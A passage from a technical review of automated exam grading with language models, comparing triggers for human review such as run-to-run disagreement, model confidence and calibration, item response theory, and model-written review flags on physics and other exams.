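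The single models were less accurate because many wrong scores had a certainty above 0.7. The paper doesn't give a false-negative rate (the share of wrong scores that went unflagged), but its other figures give a rough lower bound on how many wrong scores were accepted without review. After review, about 22% of GPT-4.1-nano's scores were still wrong. The human graders were wrong on at most about 9% of all answers, so at least about 13% of answers had a wrong score that nobody reviewed. These are statistical estimates for a typical student and question, so the true figure could be somewhat different.

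The simulation probably overstates how well the review step works, because the replacement scores came from the same people whose grades defined the reference. On the assignments with three graders, if all three gave different scores, each score counted as correct, so any replacement did too. A new reviewer would not have this advantage.

After comments from the journal's reviewers, the team also tried GPT-5, then OpenAI's flagship model. With one run per answer, 74% of its course grades fell within the human range. With seven runs and human review of the flagged answers, the figure rose to 87%, and this approach saved about 93% of the grading time. Korthals and colleagues conclude that large reasoning models might eliminate the need for human oversight.

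That may be right for this course, as even the single-run grades were never more than half a grade point outside the range, and current models are stronger. But the low number of flags is poor evidence for it. GPT-5's scores were very consistent whether or not they matched the human grades, so there was little disagreement to flag. When the team pooled GPT-5 with two weaker models, Codestral 25.01 and Llama 3.3 70B, 96% of course grades fell within the range after review, compared with only 24% before it. The pooled vote did better after review because it sent far more answers to people, including some that GPT-5 had consistently scored wrong, but it saved only about 40% of the grading time.

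### When every run makes the same mistake

Repeated runs reveal an error only if the model doesn't make it every time. If a model gives the same wrong score on every run, twenty runs will look more reassuring than three but will be no more accurate.

A bad transcript is an obvious cause of errors that repeat across runs. In UC Irvine's 171-answer test, all the repeated runs used the same transcript of each answer, and 27 of those transcripts were problematic. In one, the model dropped part of a nested fraction and changed the student's 3⁴⁻¹ to 3⁴⁺³, which has the correct exponent. Scoring that transcript again can't recover what the student wrote. The ETH Zurich physics exam, discussed in a later section, used a similar filter based on the spread between runs, so it also could only detect errors that vary from run to run.

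One remedy is to repeat the transcription as well. In the 3 + 2 = 6 example from the first section, only one of the three transcripts corrected the student's mistake. If the software had scored each transcript separately, that one might have earned full credit and the other two less. The UC Irvine rule flags answers that receive full credit exactly once, and a reviewer looking at the page would have seen the mistake. Repeating the transcription won't help if the model misreads the handwriting the same way each time, as it might with a faint minus sign.

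A second transcription tool is more likely to make different mistakes, but it can add many of its own. Yu and colleagues found 84% of GPT-4.1-mini's transcripts acceptable on the difficult set, compared with 55% of Mathpix's. Mathpix therefore failed on at least 29% of the answers where GPT-4.1-mini succeeded, measured as a share of the whole set. Flagging every difference between the two tools would send all of those answers to review, even though GPT-4.1-mini's transcripts were already acceptable. The team has no automatic way to choose between conflicting transcripts or scores and currently relies on people.

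On the first Amsterdam assignment, Korthals and colleagues varied the prompt by shuffling the order of the rubric criteria, telling the model to act as a strict, lenient, meticulous or sloppy grader, and translating the prompts so that the runs covered six languages. None of this made the final scores more accurate, and the translations made them slightly worse. More random sampling helped GPT-4.1-nano, but only when the team took the majority of the 20 scores. These variations may have done so little because they all put the same answer and criteria to the same model.

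Using different models worked better in Amsterdam, even when all three came from OpenAI. The ensemble's certainty values fell into two fairly distinct groups on either side of the 0.7 threshold, with most correct scores in one and most wrong scores in the other. However, Korthals and colleagues note that earlier researchers have warned against ensembles of very similar models, which can underestimate uncertainty.

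Different models also tend to make mistakes on the same answers. Netresearch's *When AI Grading Should Hold Back*, a software company's post about its own team's research, describes a workflow that accepted a grade only if eight models agreed. The workflow graded 61.0% of the answers automatically, down from 80.0% in a less strict version, and 97.8% of those grades matched the reference grades. On the rest, about one in 45 of the accepted answers, all eight models agreed on a grade that differed from the reference.

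Independent errors would almost never coincide this often. If eight models each made the wrong pass-or-fail decision 20% of the time, independently of one another, they would all agree on only about 17% of answers, and about one in 65,000 of those unanimous decisions would be wrong. The real models agreed far more often and were wrong together far more often, so largely the same answers must have been easy or hard for all of them. Some of the mismatches may be mistakes in the reference grades, since eight models can be right when the one human grader is wrong.

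A badly worded rubric can cause scoring errors in every model at once, because they are all given the same text. In the Amsterdam course, one rubric took off the full point if the student didn't "explicitly" mention division by zero. GPT-4o often applied this to students who had written some version of "you cannot divide by 0", and 45% of the scores on that question were wrong. Korthals and colleagues changed the wording so that students only had to explain or mention "somehow" that one cannot divide by zero. In their new tests, which used other models, 14% of the scores were wrong.

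## Using the model's own confidence and requests for review

Repeated runs can't expose an error that the model makes every time. Another trigger for review is the model's confidence in its score, expressed either as a number or as a written request for a person to look at the page. Both can come from a single call. A written request can also identify a problem, such as a faint scan, that may not change the score from run to run.

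### Three sources of a confidence number

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had models decide whether an answer met a rubric item and rate their confidence in that verdict from 1 to 10. They then rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1, so an 8 became 0.78.

Software can also read the probability the model gives to the token containing its verdict. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.97, its confidence is 0.97. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues added up the probabilities of variants such as "Yes" and "YES". Some companies that sell access to models don't reveal these probabilities.

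A model can assign a high token probability to a wrong verdict. If it has just written that the student omitted the negative root, it will almost certainly give the verdict "no", whether or not the root is on the page. The probability then mostly reflects how well the verdict fits the text before it. Cong and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why token probability performed worst of the three signals they compared.

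The third source is a separate predictor, trained on past outputs that people or software have marked right or wrong. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) trained one on a language model's internal state, using the 2,304 numbers in its last layer after it finishes its answer. The predictor standardises these numbers, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. The language model itself doesn't change. For models whose internal state is inaccessible, they trained other predictors on the text of the question and answer alone.

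For drawings, a scoring system can estimate confidence by checking how small changes to the image affect the model's score. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Automated Assessment of Student-Drawn Scientific Models*, trained a small vision model to sort middle-school science drawings into three levels. They made 20 altered versions of each drawing, for example by cropping or rotating it, and averaged the model's probabilities for each level. If a slight rotation changes the level, confidence falls and the drawing can go to a teacher. Average confidence and accuracy tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.649. But the correlation compares groups of drawings, so it doesn't show how many errors a particular confidence threshold would catch.

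### Correcting overconfidence with temperature scaling

Confidence numbers are often too high. To measure this, researchers usually group scores by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its scores that are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. For example, 60 scores have 90% confidence and 75% are right, while another 40 have 60% confidence and 60% are right. The expected calibration error is then 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

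Temperature scaling corrects the numbers after training. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, used it for short exam answers. Their software computes the log-probability z of the model writing each possible grade, then converts these values to probabilities:

P(g) = exp(z_g / T) / Σₕ exp(z_h / T)

The sum runs over all possible grades h. The temperature T works as it does in sampling, but here it changes only the reported confidence. A value above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a value below 1 concentrates it on the top grade. An invented 2-point question shows the effect:

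| Grade | z | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −4 | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 16.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0 | 93.6% | 73.6% | 99.7% |

At a temperature of T = 2, the confidence in the top grade is 1/(e⁻² + e⁻¹·⁵ + 1), or 73.6%. If grades with about 94% confidence are right only 74% of the time, this temperature makes the confidence match the accuracy. The top grade is still 2, so scaling improves the confidence estimate without making the grading more accurate.

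Raikote and colleagues chose T by trying values from 0.1 to 2.0 on graded answers they had kept out of training. For a set of engineering answers, the best value was 1.816, which cut the calibration error from 0.097 to 0.046. For a master's course in data mining, the best value was 0.337, which cut the error from 0.270 to 0.094. A value below 1 means the model's confidence had been too low, although the paper presents overconfidence as the general problem. A temperature fitted on one course therefore can't safely be used for another.

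### Why good calibration is not enough

A model's confidence can be well calibrated and still be useless for choosing which scores to review. If a model gets 80% of its scores right and assigns 80% confidence to every score, its calibration is perfect, but the confidence gives no reason to review one score over another. A model that assigns 60% to every right score and 50% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, yet a 55% threshold would send all the wrong scores to review and none of the right ones.

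The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct acceptances against mistaken ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct score has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Alves and Vermeersch show how far calibration and ranking can diverge. They tested the small model Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) on 10,705 questions, nearly all about short passages. It answered 81% correctly. The last column shows how many answers each method could accept while keeping 95% of the accepted ones correct.

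| Source of confidence | Calibration error | AUC | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number stated by the model | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% |
| Second call judging the answer | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Predictor reading the internal state | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

The model's stated confidence has one of the lowest calibration errors because it stays close to the model's overall accuracy. It took only eight different values across all the answers, and no threshold on it reached the target. The trained predictor has the worst calibration in the table but ranks the answers best by far. A simple rescaling similar to temperature scaling reduced its calibration error to 0.006. Such rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't fix poor ranking.

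These results come from question answering, not grading, and a larger model might well produce more useful confidence numbers. The trained predictor was also trained on about 75,000 marked answers, far more than most courses could provide. On six datasets outside its training data, it could accept only 20.7% of answers at the same accuracy, even with a new threshold chosen on those datasets. A department that trained a predictor on last year's exam could face a similar drop when the questions change.

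### Stated confidence and repeated runs

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared stated confidence, token probability and five-run voting in grading. They tested seven openly available models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on one set of long chemistry answers and two sets of short science answers. Stated confidence had the lowest average calibration error, 0.166, compared with 0.229 for voting and 0.235 for token probability. This seems to conflict with the SURE study in Amsterdam, where flagging answers on which runs disagreed brought accuracy close to that of human graders.

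All five runs agreed on 89.5% of the verdicts, so the average confidence from voting was about 97%, but only about 74% of the verdicts were right. This 23-point gap accounts for nearly all of voting's measured calibration error. Rescaling could have removed much of it, but the comparison used raw numbers.

Cong and colleagues did rescale each signal before comparing them, and the signals ranked in a different order. On one of the same datasets, with the model gpt-oss-20b, calibration error was 0.029 for repeated runs, 0.051 for stated confidence and 0.096 for token probability. Their runs also used a range of sampling temperatures, which allowed the verdicts to vary more. They measured confidence that the student's answer was correct, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured confidence that the model's verdict was right. Neither result shows that one signal is better calibrated in general.

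In the seven-model comparison, all three signals ranked verdicts poorly. AUC, averaged separately for the smaller and larger models on each dataset, ranged from 0.57 to 0.64 for stated confidence, 0.54 to 0.58 for voting, and 0.56 to 0.66 for token probability. With the error rate limited to 5%, the best run, which used stated confidence from Llama 3.3 70B, accepted 19.5% of the verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B had better calibration and a higher AUC on the same dataset but accepted only 11.5%, because the share accepted under such a strict limit depends only on how many errors are among the most confident verdicts.

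Voting accepted almost nothing, even with an allowed error rate of 10%. All five runs agreed on 89.5% of verdicts, which therefore share the highest possible confidence score, and no threshold can separate them. If more than 10% of these verdicts are wrong, the rule has to reject them all.

Repeated runs did better in the earlier studies partly because the tasks were different. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues judged one yes-or-no item at a time, whereas Chen and Wan compared complete sets of three decisions. If each of three items had an 89.5% chance of a unanimous vote, independently of the others, 28% of answers would show some disagreement, which is within the 22% to 37% that Chen and Wan found. In Amsterdam, scores had five possible levels, each model ran twenty times, and the best results came from pooling three models.

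The measures also differed. The Amsterdam team reported the accuracy of all scores after people had replaced the flagged ones, while the 5% limit applies only to scores that nobody reviewed. Suppose a trigger sends half the answers to reviewers who make no mistakes, and 10% of the other half are wrong. The final error rate is 5%, but the error rate among accepted scores is 10%, twice the limit. Chen and Wan's rules would mostly have failed to meet the limit too, since only one of the six results in the previous section had an accepted-score error below 5%.

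A score can be uncertain because the answer itself is ambiguous. Cong and colleagues added a measure of this ambiguity to their trained classifier. They took about 450 answers that people had already marked and grouped those with similar wording. A new answer counted as highly ambiguous if it was close to a group in which half the answers were correct and half were not. With this measure included, deferring the least certain 40% of answers raised accuracy on the rest from 70.4% to about 90%. But the grouping ignored the question, so wording that was clearly right for one question and clearly wrong for another could count as ambiguous.

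### Retraining on teachers' corrections

A teacher who corrects a doubtful score also produces a new training example. Raikote and colleagues built their system around this:

1. Train a 7-billion-parameter language model on graded answers from past exams.
2. Fit the temperature on other graded answers.
3. On a new exam, accept the most likely grade if its probability reaches a threshold.
4. Send the remaining answers to a teacher.
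5. Retrain part of the model on the teacher's grades and refit the temperature.

Retraining on a few corrections can make a model lose what it had learned. The system therefore mixes in old examples from the three past questions most similar to each question that needed a correction. In a trial with a different model, leaving out the old examples reduced agreement with human grades from 0.863 to 0.025.

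Those figures are quadratic weighted kappa, an agreement measure in which a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Raikote and colleagues set 0.80 as their quality target and report that the system can score 35% to 65% of answers at that level. In their round-by-round results, the system accepted 35.1% of the data mining answers with an agreement of 0.882, and 44.6% of the engineering answers with 0.840. None of the rounds that met the target came near 65%. On elementary-school science questions the model had not seen, the best result was 0.764, below the target.

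An agreement of 0.882 still allows many small errors. The breakdown of the 131 data mining answers in the test implies that only 21 of the 46 accepted grades matched the teacher's exactly, although 41 were within one point, and most of these questions were worth 10 points. The threshold did separate large errors from small ones, with an average error of 0.70 points among accepted grades and 2.17 among the rest.

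It is less clear that the corrections improved the grading. Agreement on accepted data mining answers rose from 0.458 to 0.882 after one round, but the system had sent only 3 of the previous 130 answers for correction. Across all test answers, accepted or not, the average error rose from 1.43 to 1.47 points on familiar questions and fell from 2.31 to 2.02 on new ones. Much of the gain in agreement probably came from accepting far fewer answers.

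The corrections were also simulated with existing grades. Refitting the temperature would be harder in a real course because the procedure uses accepted answers, which nobody would have graded by hand. Hand-grading an audit sample could supply those grades.

The system computes a probability for every grade, which is an advantage for partial credit, but its threshold uses only the largest one. In the T = 2 column of the earlier table, accepting a 2 would lead to an average error of 0.16 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.36 points. If the remaining 26% were all on grade 1, the confidence would be the same but the average error would be only 0.26 points.

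### Requests for review in words

Some systems ask the model to flag doubtful work and give a reason, because a confidence number doesn't show a reviewer where to look. An illegible line may only need a new scan, while an unclear criterion may need the instructor to make a decision for the whole class.

AlGhamdi's written rules required Claude Code to flag any drawing that was cut off, partly hidden or too faint, and to give the student the benefit of the doubt for anything visible. Each flag report lists the score, the model's confidence, the readability of the page, the problem and a recommended action. Sapkota and Murshed propose an audit in which each flag would also come with an explanation.

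The model flagged 46 of the 60 exams, mostly because of a rule rather than low confidence. The rule required a flag whenever the total was within two marks of a grade boundary. With boundaries at 10, 14 and 17 out of 20, that covered every total from 8 to 19. Checking scores where a small error could change the grade makes sense, but ordinary code could apply this rule, and here it selected most of the class.

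The model's reasons can be wrong too. AlGhamdi checked the feedback on 20 exams and found that more than 90% of the explanations for lost marks were accurate on every type of question except drawings, where only 3 of 11 were accurate. Notes students wrote near a drawing sometimes influenced the feedback. A review request about a drawing could therefore send the reviewer to the wrong part of the page.

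A model can only report problems that it detects. If it reads a 7 as a 1 and the rest of the line still makes sense, nothing prompts it to flag the handwriting as unclear. It also can't report work that the scan left out.

### How the flags performed on physics exams

*Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test. GPT-5.5 scored 10,364 scanned pages from the national theory exam in India's Physics Olympiad programme, the camp that selects the Olympiad team, and a university exam in quantum mechanics. The official results were already out, so the automated scores affected nobody.

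The model scored everything twice. After studying the disagreements in the first round, the team told it to work page by page and identify the evidence for each mark. In the second round, it also labelled its confidence in each question part and could request human review. (The next section covers similar flags on the ETH Zurich physics exam.) The average gap between automated and official marks, as a share of the maximum, was much smaller where confidence was high:

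| Exam | High confidence | Medium or low confidence |
|---|---:|---:|
| National theory exam | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| Selection camp, theory | 5.3% | 27.1% |
| Selection camp, experiments | 6.9% | 25.6% |
| Quantum mechanics | 9.8% | 28.2% |

The labels are clearly informative, but they missed many large errors. In the selection camp, 1,724 of the 1,898 scored question parts had high confidence and no review request. Accepting those marks would give 91% coverage, but 87 of them (5.0%) differed from the official mark by more than one point.

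The published percentages imply that about 150 of the 1,898 parts had errors that large. Reviewing the other 174 parts would have caught about 60 of them, or 40%, with roughly one found in every three reviews. That is far better than choosing parts at random, but more than half of the large errors would still have reached students. Pathak and colleagues recommend using the labels to decide what examiners check first, with an examiner still approving the final marks.

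The model often gave too much credit. It awarded points for plausible symbols, text or diagrams where examiners had given zero, and sometimes gave too many points for a final answer that looked correct but followed faulty reasoning. It also missed required features of diagrams and applied the rules for carried-forward errors differently from the examiners. In experimental work, it could identify the table, graph and conclusion but still misjudge whether they supported one another.

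One quantum mechanics question required a diagram of a rotation in two dimensions. A student drew a circuit instead and described the method in general terms. The first-round rubric required only a "correct diagram" and a mathematical description, and the model gave the answer 2 points out of 3. The official mark was 0.5. After the team listed the required axes, rotation and operations separately in the rubric, the model also gave 0.5. Across the 40 students, exact agreement on this question rose from 15% to 45%.

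Errors like this may be hard to catch with confidence labels, because the work appears to meet the rubric as written. The first round had no labels, so this can't be confirmed for the circuit diagram. The revised instructions were based on disagreements over these same exams, so results on a new exam may be worse than those in the second round.

Partial credit remained the hardest to assign. In the second round, the model matched the official mark exactly on 70% of all question parts, but on only 32.8% of those where the official mark was partial. Examiners had checked the official marks, but nobody had independently regraded the papers, so a second examiner might have agreed with the model's mark in some of the 87 cases with large differences.

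## Comparing three triggers on one physics exam

The triggers described so far were mostly tested on different exams, so their results are hard to compare. One exam allows a closer comparison because researchers scored it with three generations of software, using a different trigger with each. Students at ETH Zurich, a technical university in Switzerland, took it in January 2024. It had four thermodynamics problems divided into 18 parts, and the pass mark was 26 out of 65 points. Of the 434 students, 252 let researchers use their handwritten solutions.

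Kortemeyer brought the three studies together in November 2026 and labelled them 2024, 2025 and 2026. He plotted each student's automated total against the total from the teaching assistants and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in the automated totals that the line accounts for, so it is 1 if every student's point lies on the line. Full agreement also requires a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, because a system that always gives half the assistants' score also has an R² of 1.

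### 2024: accepting or rejecting whole exams

In *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam using Artificial Intelligence*, Kortemeyer, Nöhl and Onishchuk (2024) turned the handwriting into text with Mathpix and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. GPT-4-32k, an older OpenAI model, then scored every part ten times. They used the average as the score and the standard deviation as the measure of doubt.

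The trigger added up the standard deviations across the exam. It accepted the whole exam if the sum was below 10 points and the total score was above 1. The second condition was meant to catch failed transcriptions, where all ten runs may give the same score near zero because there is almost nothing to read.

One student's solution to the first problem shows how loose the limit was. The standard deviations for its five parts were 0.225, 0.231, 0.090, 0.420 and 0.488, which add up to 1.45 points. At that rate, the total for all 18 parts would be about 5.2 points, well within the limit.

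The rule accepted 212 of the 252 exams, or 84.1%, and R² rose only from 0.459 to 0.491. It did even less for the decision that mattered most to students, which was whether they passed. Applying the course's own method to the automated scores gave a pass mark of 24 points. The published precision and recall then imply the following counts:

| | Exams | Wrong pass or fail result | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
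| Accepted | 212 | 82 | 38.7% |
| Flagged | 40 | 13 | 32.5% |
| All | 252 | 95 | 37.7% |

In 90 of the 95 wrong results, the model failed a student whom the assistants had passed. Reviewing 40 exams at random would have caught about 15 wrong results, and the trigger caught 13. R² rose slightly even though the trigger was no better than chance at finding these errors.

Stricter limits helped somewhat. On the first problem alone, accepting only about half of the scores raised R² from 0.56 to about 0.7. The spread between runs therefore gave some information about which scores were reliable, but a loose limit on a whole exam made little use of it.

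### 2025: comparing a judgment with the student's other work

*Assessing Confidence in AI-Assisted Grading of Physics Exams through Psychometrics* (Kortemeyer and Nöhl, 2024; journal version 2025) scored the same exam with newer models. GPT-4o transcribed the pages, and GPT-4-Turbo judged how fully the work met each rubric item, from 0% to 100%. The share of the item's credit that the model awarded, written q below, is the average of ten runs.

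The trigger compares q with the result one would expect from this student on this item. The expectation comes from item response theory, a statistical method that test designers use to study exam questions. It gives the probability that a student succeeds on an item as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination a sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. Software estimates all three from the whole table of automated scores by finding the values that make those scores most likely. This estimation needs no human grades, so staff can use the trigger before anyone has graded an exam by hand.

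The measure of doubt is the gap between expectation and award:

u = |p − q|

Take an invented item with b = −0.5 and a = 1.2. For a strong student with θ = 1.5, the exponent is −1.2 × 2 = −2.4, so p = 1/(1 + 0.09) = 0.92. For a weak student with θ = −1.5, p is 0.23. If the rule accepts gaps below 0.5, four cases are possible:

| Student | Expected (p) | Awarded (q) | Gap (u) | Decision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
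| Strong | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Accept |
| Strong | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.87 | Review |
| Weak | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.72 | Review |
| Weak | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.18 | Accept |

An ETH Zurich calculus exam provides a real example of the second row. Kortemeyer and colleagues applied the same trigger to this exam, with GPT-5 as the scorer. A strong student made a sign error at the start of a problem. The teaching assistant gave credit for later steps that followed correctly from the wrong value, but GPT-5 did not and awarded 1 point instead of 2. The trigger flagged four judgments in a row because the low marks were so unlike the student's other results.

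The trigger is weakest when a wrong score looks typical. If the model wrongly gives credit to a strong student or denies it to a weak one, the gap is small and the error isn't flagged. The trigger also sends a weak student's unusually good answer to review even when the model scored it correctly. The ability estimates come from the automated scores too, so a student whose handwriting the model misreads throughout will look weak, and further low scores will seem normal. Partial misreading is easier to detect because it produces an erratic pattern. Kortemeyer and Nöhl found that large gaps were concentrated on particular students and suggested unclear handwriting as a possible reason.

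The method also needs enough students and informative items. Kortemeyer and Nöhl warn that it fails when there are more rubric items than students. The calculus exam had only 18 usable items, and some were so easy or so hard that nearly all students got the same result. On those items, the expected result is almost the same for every student, so the gap provides little information about any individual student.

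### How much the item-response model contributed

Kortemeyer and Nöhl combined the gap with two other settings. A correctness threshold turned the average award into full or zero credit. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, an average award of 30% became full credit. An optional positive-only rule sent every judgment of "incorrect" to a person, so that only teaching assistants could deny credit. The study reports three combinations:

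| Largest gap accepted | Awards accepted | Coverage | R² |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | Credit or no credit | 80% | 0.724 |
| 0.5 | Credit only | 50% | 0.908 |
| 0.9 | Full credit in all ten runs only | 21% | 0.959 |

The first two rows differ only in the positive-only rule, so that rule accounts for the whole increase from 0.724 to 0.908. In the last row, the item-response model has almost no effect, because when the grading model awards full credit, the gap exceeds 0.9 only if the expected result is below 0.1. Kortemeyer and Nöhl also observed that changing the gap limit over a wide range made little difference, while the positive-only rule had a strong effect.

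The best 2025 figures therefore mainly support accepting a judgment when the model gives credit. The calculus exam tests the item-response model more directly, because one of its settings accepted zeros as well as credit. Accepting 81% of the judgments raised R² from 0.85 to 0.89. When the team also sent nearly all zeros to human review and tightened the gap limit, R² reached 0.95, but only about 30% of judgments were accepted without review.

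### 2026: letting the model name the doubtful parts

In the latest study, Kortemeyer gave GPT-6 Astra the complete scanned exam and a 25-page document containing the questions, solutions and rubric. The model scored 95 yes-or-no criteria in one response and named the parts that a person should review. Its reasons for review included illegible writing, conflicting final answers, missing pages and unclear rubric rules. A score of zero did not by itself require review if the model was confident in it.

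A single doubtful criterion sent the whole part to a person. The filter accepted 62.8% of the rubric judgments, and R² rose from 0.938 to 0.980. The aircraft-engine problem, which included a hand-drawn diagram, had the lowest coverage at 45.7%. It also improved the most, with R² rising from 0.858 to 0.973.

The flags removed much of the scatter, which R² measures, but automated scores still tended to be too high. For a student with 30 points from the assistants, the fitted line for complete exams gives an automated total about 1.8 points higher, or roughly 6%. For a student with 20 points on the accepted parts, the line for accepted work gives an automated total about 1.4 points higher, or roughly 7%.

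Kortemeyer could not tell which criteria the model used to flag judgments. The flags also have no threshold that staff could adjust. A department that has time to review only 20% of the judgments cannot pick the most doubtful 20% from the 37% that the model flagged.

### Most of the improvement came before any review

These are the main results for the whole exam:

| Study | Unit accepted or rejected | Coverage | R² before filtering | R² after filtering |
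|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2024 | Whole exam | 84.1% | 0.459 | 0.491 |
| 2025, credit only | Rubric item | 50% | 0.435 | 0.908 |
| 2025, full credit in all runs | Rubric item | 21% | 0.435 | 0.959 |
| 2026 | Problem part | 62.8% | 0.938 | 0.980 |

The unfiltered scores changed the most. Without any review, the 2026 system's scores fit the assistants' totals better than the 2025 system's scores did on the half of the judgments that the 2025 system accepted.

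Kortemeyer also compared three parts across all years, using the same students and no filter. These are the best-controlled figures in the study:

| Task | R² in 2024 | R² in 2025 | R² in 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Derive a mean temperature | 0.356 | 0.364 | 0.888 |
| Draw an engine cycle | 0.003 | 0.081 | 0.803 |
| Calculate a gas's pressure and mass | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.743 |

The two earlier systems scored the engine diagram from a written description. GPT-6 Astra received the drawing itself, which probably explains part of the gain. The newer model and the revised rubric may explain the rest, but Kortemeyer can't separate these causes. He also can't rule out that the public exam and its solution were in the model's training data, though that wouldn't give the model any particular student's answers.

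### Why the figures do not rank the triggers

R² after filtering was highest with the 2026 flags and lowest with the 2024 standard deviations, but this doesn't show which trigger is best, because each worked on scores from a different model, with different rubric wording and a different way of reading the page. Before filtering, the 2024 scores were often badly wrong, while the 2026 scores already fitted well. Nobody has tried the flags on the 2024 scores or the standard deviations on the 2026 scores.

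The unit of review also differed, which can change coverage a great deal. Suppose a system flags 10% of its judgments as doubtful, spread at random over an exam with 85 judgments. If people review only the flagged judgments, coverage is 90%. If one flag sends a whole part of five judgments to review, coverage falls to 0.9⁵, or 59%. If one flag sends the whole exam to review, almost no exams are accepted without it. Real flags cluster on difficult pages, so coverage would fall less steeply, but the order would stay the same.

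Reviewing a smaller unit doesn't always save the reviewer work. A reviewer checking a single item usually has to read the steps around it, and could judge the neighbouring items with little extra effort. Reviewing a whole part wastes some effort on judgments that were fine, but it can save the reviewer from returning to the same page several times.

#### How accepting only credit inflates the fit

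In the filtered 2025 and 2026 results, each student's total covers only the accepted work, and the amount of accepted work varies from student to student. Under the positive-only rule, this alone can produce a high R². Kortemeyer gives a hypothetical case in which half of the accepted awards are wrong and the fit is still perfect. With one-point items and three invented students, it looks like this:

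| Student | Accepted items | Model's points | Assistants' points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 30 | 30 | 15 |

The three students lie exactly on a line, so R² is 1. The slope of 2 reveals the problem, which is why Kortemeyer also reports slope and offset.

R² can be high even when the wrong awards are spread less neatly. Suppose the number of accepted items is equally likely to be anything from 5 to 45, and a coin toss decides whether the assistants gave credit for each one. The model's points then have a variance of 140, the assistants' points have a variance of 41.25, and the covariance is 70. R² is 70²/(140 × 41.25), or 0.85, although the model's awards contain no information about which items deserve credit. It is high because students with more accepted items get more points from both the model and the assistants.

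The actual 2025 result was much better than a coin toss, but the fitted line still shows a sizeable error that the R² of 0.908 does not reflect. At 50% coverage, the line had an offset of 3.36 and a slope of 1.04, so a student to whom the assistants gave 20 points on the accepted items got about 24.2 from the model. The model gave every accepted item full credit, so it can't have underscored any of them. The extra 4.2 points are therefore all overscoring by the assistants' standard, and they make up about 17% of the points the model awarded that student.

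Lin's concordance coefficient is a stricter measure. Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025) used it in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence* to compare repeated runs on another ETH Zurich exam. The coefficient is twice the covariance divided by the sum of both variances and the squared difference between the means, so it falls when one set of scores is higher or more spread out than the other. For students A, B and C it is 0.36.

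#### Parts that dropped out of the analysis

The 2025 analysis left out every part on which the model gave no credit for any item. The exam was too long for many students to finish, so Kortemeyer and Nöhl assumed students had skipped those parts. But Kortemeyer reports that the assistants had given some credit on 43% of them.

Leaving these parts out removed some of the model's worst errors from the fit. It also made coverage look higher, because coverage was calculated only from the remaining judgments. If the missing parts had accounted for a quarter of all judgments, the reported 50% would be 37.5% of all judgments. The published records don't allow an exact correction. The 2026 figure of 62.8% counts every part, including blank ones.

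In a real exam, someone would have to look at those pages. Confirming that a page is blank takes seconds, but if nobody does it, students whose work the model failed to read get no credit for it.

#### Errors that cancel in the total

In one trial in the 2024 study, the model scored all 22 rubric items of the first problem separately, and its item errors for one student nearly cancelled out. Averaged over ten runs, the model gave the student 11.535 points, and the assistants gave 11.5. But the model had awarded 2.685 points too many on five items and 2.65 too few on sixteen others, so item errors adding up to about 5.3 points shifted the total by only 0.035.

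The largest error was on an energy balance worth 1 point. The assistants gave it 0, while the model gave it 0.92 on average. The standard deviation of the model's scores across runs was 0.17, among the five lowest of the 22 items, so a trigger based on that spread would have ranked this score among the safer ones.

Random variation also shrinks when many item scores are added together. On the chemistry exam, Cvengros and Kortemeyer ran the model five times and found that real differences accounted for 96.7% of the variation in total scores but 83.6% of the variation in scores for single problem parts. The rest came from changes between runs. A trigger that looks reliable on total scores may therefore be much less reliable on single parts, where a reviewer has to find the error.

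Whether errors that cancel out in the total matter depends on how the scores are used. In the first round of the Indian Physics Olympiad study, Pathak and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 between automated and official totals, although the marks differed on 37% of question parts. At the final selection camp, the automated totals still gave the same five students for the national team. Errors that cancel out do little harm when choosing a team, but they can do more harm to a student who reads the feedback on each step or whose score is one point below the pass mark.

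### A checklist for a fair comparison

The 2026 scores would be a good basis for a direct test of all three triggers. The item-response trigger could use them as they are, since there are 252 students and only 95 criteria. The standard deviations would require running GPT-6 Astra several more times on each exam. A fair comparison would then need the following:

1. **The same answers and the same scores.** Each trigger should judge one fixed set of automated scores, with the same rubric and the same human reference grades, which can contain mistakes of their own. Blank parts and parts with zero credit stay in.
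2. **The same coverage and unit of review.** The model's flags can't be adjusted, so the other two triggers should be set to accept the same 62.8% of judgments, also in whole parts. A random selection of the same size shows how much any trigger adds.
3. **Errors counted item by item.** The report should give accepted-score error both as a rate and in points, with overscoring and underscoring listed separately. Pass or fail errors deserve their own line, as the 2024 results show.
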